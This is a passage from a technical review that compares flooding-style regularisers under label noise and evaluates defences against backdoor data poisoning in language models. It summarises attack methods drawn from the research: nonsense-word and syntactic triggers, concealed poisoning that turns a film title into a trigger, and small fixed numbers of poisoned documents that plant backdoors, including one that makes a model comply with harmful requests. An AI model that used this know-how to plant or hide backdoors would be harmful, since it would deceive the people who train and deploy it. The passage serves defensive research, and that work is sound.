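With 10% of the labels flipped, flooding alone raised accuracy by five to seven points over ordinary training and by two to three points over early stopping. Adding early stopping to flooding changed accuracy by less than a point in every case, so the last epoch of a flooded run was about as accurate as any earlier one.

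Ishida and colleagues describe the flips as a change in the lowest achievable risk, which suggests that they flipped test labels too. The reported accuracies are consistent with this, since none exceeds the 99%, 95% or 90% that a perfect classifier would then score. If so, the drop in accuracy as noise rises from 1% to 10% overstates how much the noise harmed the network, but comparisons within a row are still fair.

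Early stopping may have been at a disadvantage here. It had to pick a single epoch using a validation set so small that each accuracy estimate has a standard error of roughly three or four points. Flooding used the same validation set to choose *b*, but neighbouring flood levels probably give similar models, whereas a network trained on 100 examples can change a lot from one epoch to the next. Ishida and colleagues also point out that the best epoch in one run may be a poor choice in the next, because it depends on the random starting weights and the order of the batches.

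The chosen flood level rises with the noise in all three datasets, and there is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose a classifier knows every true label, and a share ε of the labels is flipped at random between two classes. The classifier does best by giving the true label a probability of 1 − ε, and its average loss is then

−(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) − ε ln ε

For a network that has not fitted the flipped labels, the lowest expected training loss from label noise alone is 0.06, 0.20 and 0.33 at the three noise levels. A training loss well below that value means the network has started to fit the flips. On Spiral, where the classes hardly overlap, the chosen flood levels are between half and three quarters of these values. A good flood level therefore depends on the noise rate. A defender with real data may not know that rate and would have to search for a good level.

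### Benchmarks without added noise

Ishida and colleagues also tested flooding on five image datasets without added label noise: MNIST, Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tried flood levels only up to 0.10. In the table, "*b* = 0" means that no flooding performed best in validation.

| Dataset and set-up | Neither | Flooding | Early stopping | Both |
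|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 98.45% | 98.76% | 98.48% | 98.66% |
| MNIST, weight decay | 98.53% | 98.58% | 98.51% | 98.64% |
| MNIST, batch normalisation | 98.60% | 98.72% | 98.66% | 98.65% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, plain | 92.27% | 93.15% | 92.24% | 92.90% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, weight decay | 92.21% | 92.53% | 92.24% | 93.15% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, batch normalisation | 92.98% | 93.80% | 92.81% | 93.74% |
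| SVHN, plain | 92.38% | 92.78% | 92.41% | 92.79% |
| SVHN, weight decay | 93.20% | *b* = 0 | 92.99% | 93.42% |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 75.38% | 75.31% | 74.98% | 75.52% |
| CIFAR-10, augmentation and falling learning rate | 88.05% | 89.61% | 88.06% | 89.48% |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 46.00% | 45.83% | 46.87% | 46.73% |
| CIFAR-100, augmentation and falling learning rate | 63.38% | 63.70% | 63.24% | *b* = 0 |

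The most accurate setup on every dataset used flooding. The gain was about one and a half percentage points on CIFAR-10 with augmentation (training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images) and less than a point elsewhere. Without augmentation, flooding slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, with or without early stopping, and on its own gave no useful gain on CIFAR-10. Many of the differences may be chance, because the table doesn't report variation between runs and sampling error alone is 0.3 to 0.5 points at these accuracies on CIFAR's 10,000 test images.

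Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger baseline and averaged five runs. Accuracy with flooding was 94.58% on CIFAR-10, against 94.59% without it, and 77.25% on ImageNet, against 77.24%. It rose by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.6 to 0.7 on two language tasks. Flooding seems to add very little to well-trained image classifiers when most labels are correct. Ishida and colleagues found larger gains in their noisy tests, but those used tiny datasets, so they do not establish how much flooding would help a large network on a noisy image collection.

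### Less confidence, but not necessarily less memorisation

In the benchmark tests, the flood level selected by validation often left training error at zero. Ishida and colleagues present this as compatible with their aim of avoiding zero loss rather than zero error. It is a serious limitation for handling wrong labels, because a network with zero training error on a noisy dataset predicts every wrong label.

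A network always predicts an example's given label if it assigns that label a probability above one half, which corresponds to a loss below ln 2, or 0.693. An example whose given label the network does not predict therefore has a loss of at least 0.693. If the average loss is *b*, such examples make up at most *b*/0.693 of the total.

At *b* = 0.05, at most about 7% of the training examples can remain unfitted. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the network must have fitted at least 64% of the wrong ones, even if every unfitted example is mislabelled. This floor is within the range that Ishida and colleagues searched on their benchmarks, and it would guarantee substantial memorisation at that noise level. A higher floor allows more examples to remain unfitted, but doesn't ensure that they are the mislabelled ones.

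A small batch, invented for this report, illustrates how this works. Nine correctly labelled examples each have a loss of 0.05 and one mislabelled example has a loss of 2.0, so the mean loss is 0.245. The network gives each of the nine correct labels a probability of 0.951 and the wrong label a probability of 0.135.

With *b* = 0.3, the mean loss is below the floor, so the step reverses. The push on the given label's score is 1 − *p*, which is 0.865 for the mislabelled example and 0.049 for each clean one. The reversed step therefore pushes down the wrong label's score about 18 times as hard as the correct label's score on a clean example. This is desirable because the step mainly undoes the fit to the wrong label.

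Reversing the gradient soon raises the mean loss above 0.3, however, and the next step is gradient descent, with much the same ratio in the opposite direction. With *b* = 0.2, this batch's mean loss would have been above the floor from the start, so the network would have been learning the wrong label at full strength.

A batch of ten examples, one of them mislabelled, can meet a floor of 0.3 whether or not the network has memorised the wrong label. If the nine clean examples each have a loss of 0.01 and the mislabelled one has a loss of 2.91, the mean is 0.3 and the network gives the wrong label a probability of only 0.05. If all ten have a loss of 0.3, the mean is the same, but the network has memorised the wrong label and gives it a probability of 0.74.

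Which of these happens depends partly on which examples the network learns first. If it fits clean examples first, it reaches the floor while most of the wrong labels are still unfitted, and flooding may keep it near that state. If it fits the bad examples first, it has already learned them by the time it reaches the floor, and the flooded objective does not single them out for removal. Some backdoor defences reverse the gradient in a similar way to make quickly learned examples stand out.

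### A floor for every example

Xie and colleagues also found that when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with *b* = 0.03, the average loss stayed near the floor while many individual losses were far from it. Flooded networks also varied more between runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the class probabilities of two trained networks differed on the training images by an average of 0.0003 without regularisation and 0.0221 with flooding. The standard deviation of test accuracy between runs rose from 0.16 to 0.29 points.

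Their alternative, iFlood, applies the floor to each example before averaging. With ℓᵢ for the loss of example *i*, the objective is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ (|ℓᵢ − *b*| + *b*)

When the floor applies to each example's loss separately, the same training step pushes losses above the floor down towards it and losses below it up. Batch size no longer biases the objective, because the average of the per-example terms over batches equals their average over the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, the difference between runs fell to 0.0053 and test accuracy rose to 94.95%.

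The change removes the flexibility that might have left mislabelled examples unfitted. With a per-example floor of 0.2, the loss on the mislabelled example in the invented batch keeps falling until it reaches 0.2, where the network gives the wrong label a probability of 0.82. *AdaFlood* (Bae, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a variant with higher floors for difficult examples, reports the same effect on a real labelling error. iFlood drove the loss on an image wrongly labelled "cat" down to the floor of 0.03, which corresponds to a probability of 0.97 for that label.

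Xie and colleagues nevertheless give a theoretical reason to use iFlood with noisy labels. Suppose the noise is symmetric, with rate α and *K* classes. If the network gives the label in the dataset a probability *q* of being the true class, the chance of seeing that label is

(1 − α)*q* + α(1 − *q*)/(*K* − 1)

Maximum likelihood selects the network that makes the observed labels most probable. Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound on the negative logarithm of this probability and show that the bound is lowest at *q* = 1 − α. The loss at that point is −ln(1 − α), which they propose as the flood level. This level is 0.11 for 10% noise and 0.51 for 40%.

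The bound is a weak basis for the claim that iFlood removes noise. At any ordinary noise rate, the original expression increases with *q*, so a network flexible enough to set *q* separately for every example would maximise the likelihood by fitting every label fully, at *q* = 1. The target of 1 − α comes from the bound rather than the likelihood. Even at 40% noise, the target is a probability of 0.6. Because this is above one half, a network that reaches it on every example still predicts every wrong label in its training set.

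Xie and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 10% to 40% of the training examples in CIFAR-10 and in SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, then tested on clean labels. In their plots, iFlood did better than flooding and unregularised training on both datasets, and its advantage grew with the share of wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, it also beat label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened labels, and a direct penalty on confident predictions. The comparison does not include early stopping or methods designed for noisy labels, such as ELR.

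It is unclear why a method that aims to fit every wrong label should help. One possible explanation is that a network needs to change its weights less to give a wrong label a probability of 0.6 than 0.99, and so may disturb its predictions on similar images less. This would agree with Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernel result, where the harm from memorising a label depends on how far it changes other predictions. Another is that the networks failed to bring the loss on many mislabelled examples down to the floor. Training error on the wrong labels would distinguish these explanations, but Xie and colleagues report only performance on clean test data.

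They found that training accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 dropped sharply under flooding as *b* rose. With iFlood, it held steady until *b* passed about 0.60. This is close to 0.693, the loss at which the given label's probability falls to one half and the model could start to predict another class. They count the drop under flooding as a defect because it leaves clean examples misclassified. On noisy data, leaving some examples unfitted could help, but only if they are mostly the mislabelled ones.

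Later work has applied per-group floors to other problems. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025), for example, adapts flooding to datasets whose classes differ greatly in size.

### Soft ascent-descent

Holland and Nakatani keep the separate treatment of each example but replace the abrupt switch at the floor with a gradual one. Their method, soft ascent-descent, multiplies the gradient of each example's loss by

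φ(ℓᵢ − *b*), where φ(*x*) = *x*/√(*x*² + 1)

The factor is positive above the floor, negative below it and near zero close to it. Its magnitude never exceeds 1, so an example with a very large loss cannot influence the model's update more than it would in ordinary training. Because the factor changes smoothly, the method is also easier to analyse. Holland and Nakatani prove that a version of it approaches a point where the gradient of its own objective is almost zero, whereas their comparable guarantee for flooding covers only a smoothed upper bound on the objective.

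The table shows the differences for the invented batch of nine clean examples and one mislabelled one. Each number is the push on the score of the given label, and a positive push makes the network fit that label more closely.

| Method | Each clean example | Mislabelled example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +0.049 | +0.865 |
| Flooding, *b* = 0.3 | −0.049 | −0.865 |
| Flooding, *b* = 0.2 | +0.049 | +0.865 |
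| iFlood, *b* = 0.2 | −0.049 | +0.865 |
| Soft ascent-descent, *b* = 0.2 | −0.007 | +0.756 |

Only flooding with the higher floor pushes the network away from the wrong label. Both per-example methods push the network towards that label and make it less confident about the correctly labelled examples. Soft ascent-descent weakens the push towards the wrong label by only about an eighth, which gives little protection.

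Holland and Nakatani added no label noise to their image experiments, so the results give only indirect evidence about mislabelled examples. After 500 epochs on CIFAR-10, the average cross-entropy was higher on test data than on training data by 3.27 for ordinary training, 1.24 for flooding and 1.17 for soft ascent-descent. On CIFAR-100, the gaps were 7.60, 3.11 and 2.70. Accuracy was similar for all the methods. The average flood levels chosen on these datasets were 0.05 and 0.01, so flooding raised the training loss far too little to explain the narrower gaps. It must have lowered the test loss, mostly by making the networks less confident when they were wrong.

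Soft ascent-descent also produced the smallest weights in these comparisons, although it doesn't explicitly penalise large weights. Its advantage over iFlood is less consistent. In a separate set of runs, it had the smaller loss gap on CIFAR-10 and, narrowly, on SVHN, while iFlood had the smaller gap on CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Holland and Nakatani say that choosing the floor is their main unsolved problem, and suggest starting from an estimate of the lowest achievable error. With noisy labels, making that estimate again requires some knowledge of the noise rate.

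### Why hovering at the floor might help

Flooding can keep improving a network for hundreds of epochs after the training loss reaches the floor *b*. Ishida and colleagues suspected that during this time the weights wander at random until they reach a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly alter the loss. Researchers often find that networks in flat regions do better on new data. As evidence, Ishida's team compared a network when a batch loss first fell below the floor with the same network at the end of training, and found that the test loss had become lower and flatter. In many runs the test loss also rose, as in ordinary overfitting, but then fell again while the training loss hovered near the floor.

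Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, showed that the movement is less random than it looks. Suppose the loss is below the floor at step *t* and above it at the next. With *g*(*w*) for the gradient of the loss at weights *w*, the network first goes uphill and then downhill:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + η*g*(*w*ₜ)

*w*ₜ₊₂ = *w*ₜ₊₁ − η*g*(*w*ₜ₊₁)

Adding the two gives

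*w*ₜ₊₂ = *w*ₜ − η[*g*(*w*ₜ + η*g*(*w*ₜ)) − *g*(*w*ₜ)]

The two steps would cancel if the gradient were the same at both places. Because the gradient changes between them, the weights move by approximately −(η²/2)∇‖*g*‖² for small η. This has the same effect as one descent step on a penalty on the squared size of the gradient, with a strength that depends on the step size. A network near the floor therefore tends to move towards places where the loss surface is less steep.

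The exact result assumes that each step uses the whole dataset, but Karakida and colleagues found the expected pattern in mini-batch training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With *b* = 0.05, the loss approached the floor around the tenth epoch, and the gradient then began to shrink. Larger initial learning rates led to smaller final gradients, as the theory predicts.

Karakida and colleagues' result is that, among networks whose loss is already near *b*, flooding favours those with smaller gradients. Xie and colleagues measured *larger* gradients under flooding than under other regularisers on the same dataset, but this is a different comparison. Ordinary training ends with almost no gradient because it ends with almost no loss, and flooding prevents the loss from falling that low.

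None of these experiments involved wrong labels, but the theory suggests how flooding might help with them. A training set might contain ten nearly identical photographs of cats, nine labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog". If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for all ten, each of the nine correct labels pulls the shared score up by 0.1, and the wrong one pulls it down by 0.9. These pulls cancel, so the gradient is close to zero along the weights that the photographs share. The average loss at that point is 0.33, the ideal value for 10% noise calculated above. A floor near 0.33 would let the network stay there without memorising the wrong label.

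If one of ten similar photographs is mislabelled "dog", a floor of 0.05 is too low for the network to settle on a probability that balances the conflicting labels. It has to use the small differences between the photographs to fit "dog" to the mislabelled one. A higher floor would allow the balance, but if nine of the ten were mislabelled "dog", the network would settle at a probability of 0.9 for "dog". An attacker's trigger can produce a group like this, in which most of the labels are wrong.

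## The case that backdoors are learned late, and can be avoided by fitting less

Poisoned examples that share a trigger can teach a model the backdoor only if training lasts long enough for the model to fit them. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, argue that a pre-trained language model learns its proper task well before it learns a trigger. Limiting training would then produce a model that does the task but lacks the backdoor. Their claim concerns fine-tuning, in which a model that has already learned from a large body of general text trains further on a smaller labelled dataset. The attacker has poisoned and released that dataset but does not control the training.

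### Task first, trigger later

The idea comes from research on label noise. Tänzer and colleagues found that pre-trained language models first learn the patterns that most examples share, then improve little for a while, and then quickly memorise wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues expected models to learn backdoors late too. They call the task's features "major" because most training examples contain them, and the trigger "subsidiary" because only the poisoned minority contains it. The model mainly learns the major features in what they call the moderate-fitting stage, and learns both in the overfitting stage that follows.

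To check this, they fine-tuned a model on poisoned film reviews from SST-2 and measured clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) at regular intervals. Both ended high, but accuracy rose first. They also plotted the model's internal representations of the reviews at a point between the two rises. The positive and negative reviews had already separated, and negative reviews with a trigger lay almost on top of those without one, so the trigger had very little effect at that point. By the end of training, the triggered reviews had split off into four clusters, one for each nonsense word used as a trigger.

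Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) also saw this order in *Maximum Entropy Loss, the Silver Bullet Targeting Backdoor Attacks*. They inserted a nonsense word into 10% of the SST-2 training reviews and fine-tuned BERT, another widely used language model. Averaged over five runs, ASR reached its final level later than accuracy did.

### Three ways to hold training back

Zhu and colleagues tried three ways to limit fitting: training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate, and reducing the effective degrees of freedom in the trainable weights.

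Lowering the learning rate and training for fewer steps are nearly equivalent. In the least-squares model of early stopping, the fit after many small steps depends almost entirely on the product of the learning rate and the number of steps, so halving either one has about the same effect. The equivalence is less exact in a real network, but Zhu and colleagues also treat the two as nearly interchangeable.

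The third restraint builds on parameter-efficient tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They used three versions of it:

- **LoRA** adds a correction to some of the weight matrices, written as the product of two thin matrices.
- **Adapter** tuning inserts small extra layers.
- **Prefix-tuning** places trainable vectors in front of the input at each layer.

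Ordinary LoRA and Adapter tuning did not keep the backdoor out. Zhu and colleagues therefore made all the added weights pass through one shared bottleneck. If **v** is the list of all the added weights, they write it as

**v** = *P*₂ σ(*P*₁**e**)

where **e** is a trainable vector and σ is an activation function. *P*₁ compresses **e** to *d* numbers and *P*₂ expands those to the full length of **v**. Training adjusts *P*₁, *P*₂ and **e** together. The bottleneck dimension *d* ranged from 256 down to 1.

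Under this formula, a small *d* does not reduce the model's capacity if *P*₂ is an ordinary linear layer, although Zhu and colleagues describe it that way. *P*₂ then has at least one trainable number for every entry of **v**, so even with *d* = 1 the model can reach any setting of the added weights that it could reach without the bottleneck. A small *d* mostly slows training. Each of the *d* intermediate numbers contributes to every update of **v**, so if they are of similar size, a bottleneck of 4 moves the added weights roughly an eighth as far per step as a bottleneck of 32. All three restraints may therefore work by limiting how far training progresses.

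### How well the restraints work

The main experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a mid-sized language model from 2019, on three datasets: SST-2, AG News (news articles sorted into four topics) and HSOL (tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language). One attack inserted meaningless words such as "cf". The other, a syntactic attack, paraphrased the whole sentence into a fixed grammatical structure, which was the trigger.

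The clearest success was against inserted words on SST-2. With Adapter tuning, cutting the bottleneck from 32 to 4 lowered ASR from 97.15% to 8.11%, while accuracy fell from 94.51% to 93.68%. A model with that accuracy misclassifies about 6% of ordinary reviews, so even a model with no backdoor would have an ASR not far below 8.11%. In most other combinations of dataset and attack, each restraint also lowered ASR much more than accuracy.

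Two further attacks on SST-2 were harder to stop. One added a fixed sentence to each poisoned review and the other rewrote the review in the style of the Bible.

| Restraint | Added sentence: accuracy | Added sentence: ASR | Bible style: accuracy | Bible style: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck 32 | 94.56% | 100.00% | 94.67% | 85.96% |
| Bottleneck 1 | 92.81% | 42.21% | 91.43% | 60.86% |
| 10 epochs | 94.89% | 99.89% | 94.23% | 86.18% |
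| 1 epoch | 90.77% | 35.20% | 93.79% | 61.84% |
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 94.78% | 100.00% | 94.23% | 86.18% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.60% | 60.75% | 91.76% | 42.21% |

Even at the tightest setting of each restraint, the backdoor still worked between a third and two thirds of the time, and accuracy fell by up to four points. Some intermediate settings had very little effect. For instance, training for two epochs still gave an attack success rate of 86.95% for the added sentence.

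Zhu and colleagues also compared moderate fitting with four other defences that look for suspicious words or inputs. Against the syntactic, added-sentence and style attacks, those defences all left ASR above 80%, while moderate fitting reduced it to about 42% each time. However, the comparison is biased towards moderate fitting, because its figure for the added-sentence attack matches the result with a bottleneck of 1, while its figure for the style attack matches the result with the lowest learning rate. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose the best setting for it, and a bottleneck of 1 would have left ASR for the style attack at 60.86%. Zhu and colleagues also reported no measure of variation between runs, which they thought unnecessary given the size of the effects.

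The restraints failed most clearly against the syntactic attack on AG News, where fewer epochs or a lower learning rate hardly reduced ASR. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing changes these articles so much that the model easily learns to recognise it. If so, a minority pattern is slow to learn only if it is also harder to detect than the features of the task, and an attacker can choose a pattern that is no harder to detect.

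### What the restraints hold back

On the two-stage account, a model should learn the trigger earlier when a larger share of its training data is poisoned. Zhu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate on SST-2 with LoRA and a bottleneck of 1. ASR for inserted words rose from 10.20% at a poisoning rate of 2.5% to 14.47% at 12.5%. For the syntactic attack, it rose from 42.11% at a rate of 10% to 65.90% at 20%. The training set always had 6,920 reviews, so the number of poisoned reviews ranged from 173 to 1,384. Because the share and the number of poisoned reviews rose together, the experiment can't show which mattered.

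In another experiment, with no attacker, Zhu and colleagues mixed the SST-2 reviews with 464 articles from AG News and trained one model on both tasks. When they cut the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, accuracy fell from 94.23% to 91.93% on the reviews and from 93.05% to 69.13% on the news articles. The lower learning rate hindered learning of a rare but legitimate task in the same way as it hinders learning of a trigger.

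Zhu and colleagues also tried fewer epochs and lower learning rates on VGG16, an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet, which they fine-tuned on poisoned CIFAR-10. When the trigger was a small patch, training for five epochs at a low learning rate lowered the attack success rate sharply and accuracy somewhat. Neither change helped when the trigger was a faint pattern blended over the whole image. Li and colleagues had reported that image networks learn poisoned examples first. Zhu and colleagues attributed the difference to those networks starting from random weights and training at higher learning rates.

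### Stopping before an ordinary phrase becomes a trigger

So far, the attacker has had to insert the trigger into the input at test time. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, wanted a backdoor that ordinary users would set off unknowingly. In one experiment they tried to make a RoBERTa model classify any negative sentence as positive if it mentioned the film "James Bond: No Time to Die". They added up to 50 poisoned examples to a version of SST-2 with 67,439 training examples, a poisoning rate of at most 0.07%.

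The simple version of the attack adds negative sentences about the film with the label "positive". Fifty of these gave an ASR of 100%. Anyone who searched the training data for the film's title would find them, so Wallace and colleagues also built a concealed version. They replaced one word or word fragment at a time in the same sentences until nothing of the title remained. They chose each replacement by estimating how training on the altered sentence would change the model's loss on sentences about the film. Fifty of the resulting strings, such as "J flows brilliant is great", gave an ASR of 49%. Neither version lowered validation accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

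Wallace and colleagues then tracked the simple version of the attack during training. The attack success rate rose gradually, while validation accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. They concluded that stopping earlier than usual gives "a moderate defense against poisoning at the cost of some prediction accuracy", but did not say how much accuracy is lost. They showed the gradual rise only for the simple attack, so the concealed one might be learned at a different speed.

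A defender who wants to stop training early has no good way to choose when. The warning signs that work for random label noise, such as falling validation accuracy, don't appear when the model learns a backdoor. Only ASR would reveal it, and Wallace and colleagues point out that a defender who doesn't know about the attack can't measure ASR. Such a defender can at best stop before accuracy peaks and accept the lower accuracy.

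The alternatives they tested were laborious. Using another language model to rank the training examples by unnaturalness put only 18 of the 50 concealed examples in the top 9%. Ranking them by similarity to misclassified test sentences worked better, but the defender had to know the trigger phrase already and read 1,555 examples to find 42 of the 50.

### Adding trusted examples

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, adopt the idea of limiting what the model can fit, but start from the opposite premise, that language models learn the backdoor faster than the task.

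Wu and colleagues' evidence comes from a Fourier analysis of BERT during fine-tuning on poisoned SST-2. A function with mostly low frequencies changes slowly as its input changes, while one with high frequencies can change a lot over a short distance. Neural networks tend to fit low frequencies first. The analysis found that the mapping from triggered inputs to the attacker's label was almost entirely low-frequency, with a high-frequency part typically about a hundredth the size of the clean task's.

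This seems to contradict the result of Liu, Shen and colleagues, who used the same model and dataset and similar triggers, but the two teams measured different things. Liu's team counted how many predictions had changed to the attacker's label. Wu's team measured the distance between the model's numerical outputs and the labels, and found that for the backdoor, the low-frequency part of this distance fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly. Both results would fit a backdoor that starts to form late and then develops abruptly.

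The defence that Wu and colleagues propose, MuScleLoRA, has three parts. The first is LoRA. The second multiplies some of the values inside LoRA by fixed scaling factors, which is meant to make the high-frequency clean task easier to learn. The third uses a few dozen examples that the defender has checked by hand. If *g* is the gradient from a batch of untrusted data and *g*_c the gradient from a batch of trusted data, the method computes

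*g*_a = (|*g* · *g*_c| / ‖*g*_c‖²) *g*_c

and updates the weights with (1 − μ)*g*_a + μ*g*. The number μ starts at 0 and grows during training. Because of the absolute value, *g*_a always points the same way as the trusted gradient, even when the untrusted batch pulls in the opposite direction. While μ is near 0, the untrusted data therefore influence only the size of each step.

The table shows what each part contributes for BERT on SST-2, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The last column gives the range of clean accuracy over the four attacks.

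| Training method | Inserted words: ASR | Added sentence: ASR | Syntactic: ASR | Style: ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.63% | 99.89% | 93.53% | 77.19% | 91.0–91.7% |
| LoRA only | 65.57% | 96.16% | 52.96% | 57.24% | 88.6–89.1% |
| Trusted gradient only | 90.13% | 100% | 86.40% | 70.61% | 90.1–91.4% |
| LoRA and scaling | 42.76% | 75.22% | 37.39% | 54.17% | 86.9–87.8% |
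| LoRA and trusted gradient | 24.89% | 20.06% | 38.92% | 45.83% | 80.6–83.2% |
| All three | 12.94% | 18.97% | 25.11% | 33.22% | 86.5–87.8% |

With LoRA alone, every attack still succeeded more than half the time. The trusted examples made the biggest difference against the added-sentence attack, but only when combined with LoRA. The full method lowers accuracy by about four points. It did better than moderate fitting on the hard case, the syntactic attack on AG News, where it cut ASR from 99.47% to 17.02%, compared with 98.16% for LoRA alone. Accuracy in that case fell from 92.78% to 86.05%.

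The limits of low capacity are clearer in a larger model. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, LoRA alone reduced ASR for inserted words to 16.56% but left it at 78% or more for the added-sentence, syntactic and style attacks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the spare capacity of large models. With all three parts of the method, ASR ranged from 10.64% to 39.03%, and accuracy was at most two points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

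Liu, Shen and colleagues use trusted data too, but after the attack has succeeded. Their method acts on the model's outputs. If the model gives class *c* a probability of *q*_c, the entropy of its prediction is

−Σ *q*_c ln *q*_c

The entropy of the model's prediction is zero when the model assigns all probability to one class and largest when every class is equally likely. Cross-entropy training on poisoned data makes this entropy very low on triggered inputs. The defender first trains the model on clean data to maximise the entropy, until the model's average internal representations of two classes almost coincide. The defender then fine-tunes the model on clean data in the usual way, which restores its performance on the task without teaching it the trigger again.

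Maximum-entropy training, like flooding, makes the model less certain. It pushes every prediction towards complete uncertainty, whereas flooding only stops the average loss from falling below a set level. A confident backdoor can therefore survive flooding.

Liu, Shen and colleagues tested six attacks on BERT. For inserted words on SST-2, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data lowered ASR only from 99.89% to 94.52%, while their method lowered it to 19.45%. On average across the six attacks, their method lowered ASR by 53 points on SST-2 and 82 points on AG News, compared with 11 and 15 points for ordinary fine-tuning. Two of the attacks on SST-2 still had an ASR above 60%. These results also depend on the defender having a full clean training set. With a tenth as much clean data, accuracy on SST-2 dropped to between 83.6% and 87.0%.

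They also suggest adding the entropy term to ordinary training to regularise against accidental dataset biases. But their success against backdoors depends mainly on the clean data, as MuScleLoRA's does on its trusted examples, and little on the order of learning. A defender with enough clean data to use either method is in a much better position than one who can only decide when to stop training.

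### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Moderate fitting relies on poison being rare compared with clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that such rarity offers little protection. They pre-trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

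Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They considered an attack successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger.

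One hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to succeed, but 250 were enough at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, which was trained on about a twentieth as much text. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had seen about the same number of poisoned documents.

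In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor depended little on the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, adding a hundred times as much clean data also made little difference.

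A simple calculation suggests why clean data dilute the poison so little. Suppose one weight responds only to the trigger, and every poisoned example closes a share *s* of the gap between that weight and the value that the attacker needs. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so it leaves the weight alone. After *k* poisoned examples, training has closed

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

of the gap, however much clean text came in between. With *s* = 0.02, this is 87% after 100 examples and 99% after 250. Adding clean text lowers the poisoning rate but also adds training steps, and the two effects cancel.

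These results weaken the case for expecting a model to learn a backdoor late because the poisoning rate is low. They also show that training for a single epoch is not a safeguard, since the fine-tuning runs used each example only once and the models still learned the backdoor. *Evaluating Backdoor Defense Techniques for Large Language Models* (Telek, 2024) likewise reports that one epoch was enough to poison a LLaMA chat model with a fixed trigger at the start of the prompt. The amount of training in an epoch also depends on the size of the dataset. One pass through 100,000 examples takes many more steps than one pass through the 6,920 reviews in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, where a single epoch did lower ASR.

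Stopping pre-training early also sacrifices performance. Accuracy on a small classification task levels off quickly, so the defender has a reasonable place to stop, but a language model keeps improving as it trains on more text. A defender who stops halfway gives up half the data and avoids only about half the poison. An attacker who expects this can write 500 poisoned documents instead of 250 to compensate.

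Still, Souly and colleagues did not test early stopping or a bottleneck as a defence, or compare when the models learned the trigger with when they learned ordinary skills. Their results are therefore compatible with models learning the trigger late, as long as they learn it before training ends. Some of the results also support moderate fitting. When the team reduced the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR above 80% rose from 20 to 90. The simple calculation predicts a sixteenfold increase, because *s* is proportional to the learning rate, so the protection was weaker than predicted. An attacker may not find it hard to add 70 more examples.

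In these experiments, more training on clean data worked better against backdoors than less training overall. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate to nearly zero. In a model that had learned to answer in German after the trigger, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers weakened the backdoor considerably. In pre-training, further clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly. Souly and colleagues did not try the full safety training that a commercial model receives, and they note that backdoors in larger models survived such training in earlier work.

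Fitting less during fine-tuning can help preserve a backdoor that is already in the pre-trained weights. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that such backdoors survive parameter-efficient fine-tuning more often than full fine-tuning. Changing only a few weights makes it harder for the model to learn a new trigger, but it also leaves more of an old one in place.

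## The case that backdoors are learned early, and can be isolated by their low loss

If a network learns a backdoor before it learns its task, making it fit the training data less closely will hurt its performance on the task without removing the backdoor. Li and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from random weights do learn the backdoor first, and they used this to build a defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL). The defender lets the network learn the backdoor, uses the unusually low loss of the poisoned images to find some of them, and then trains the network to unlearn them. The defender must control training, but doesn't need clean data or need to know which images are poisoned, how many there are, or whether there are any.

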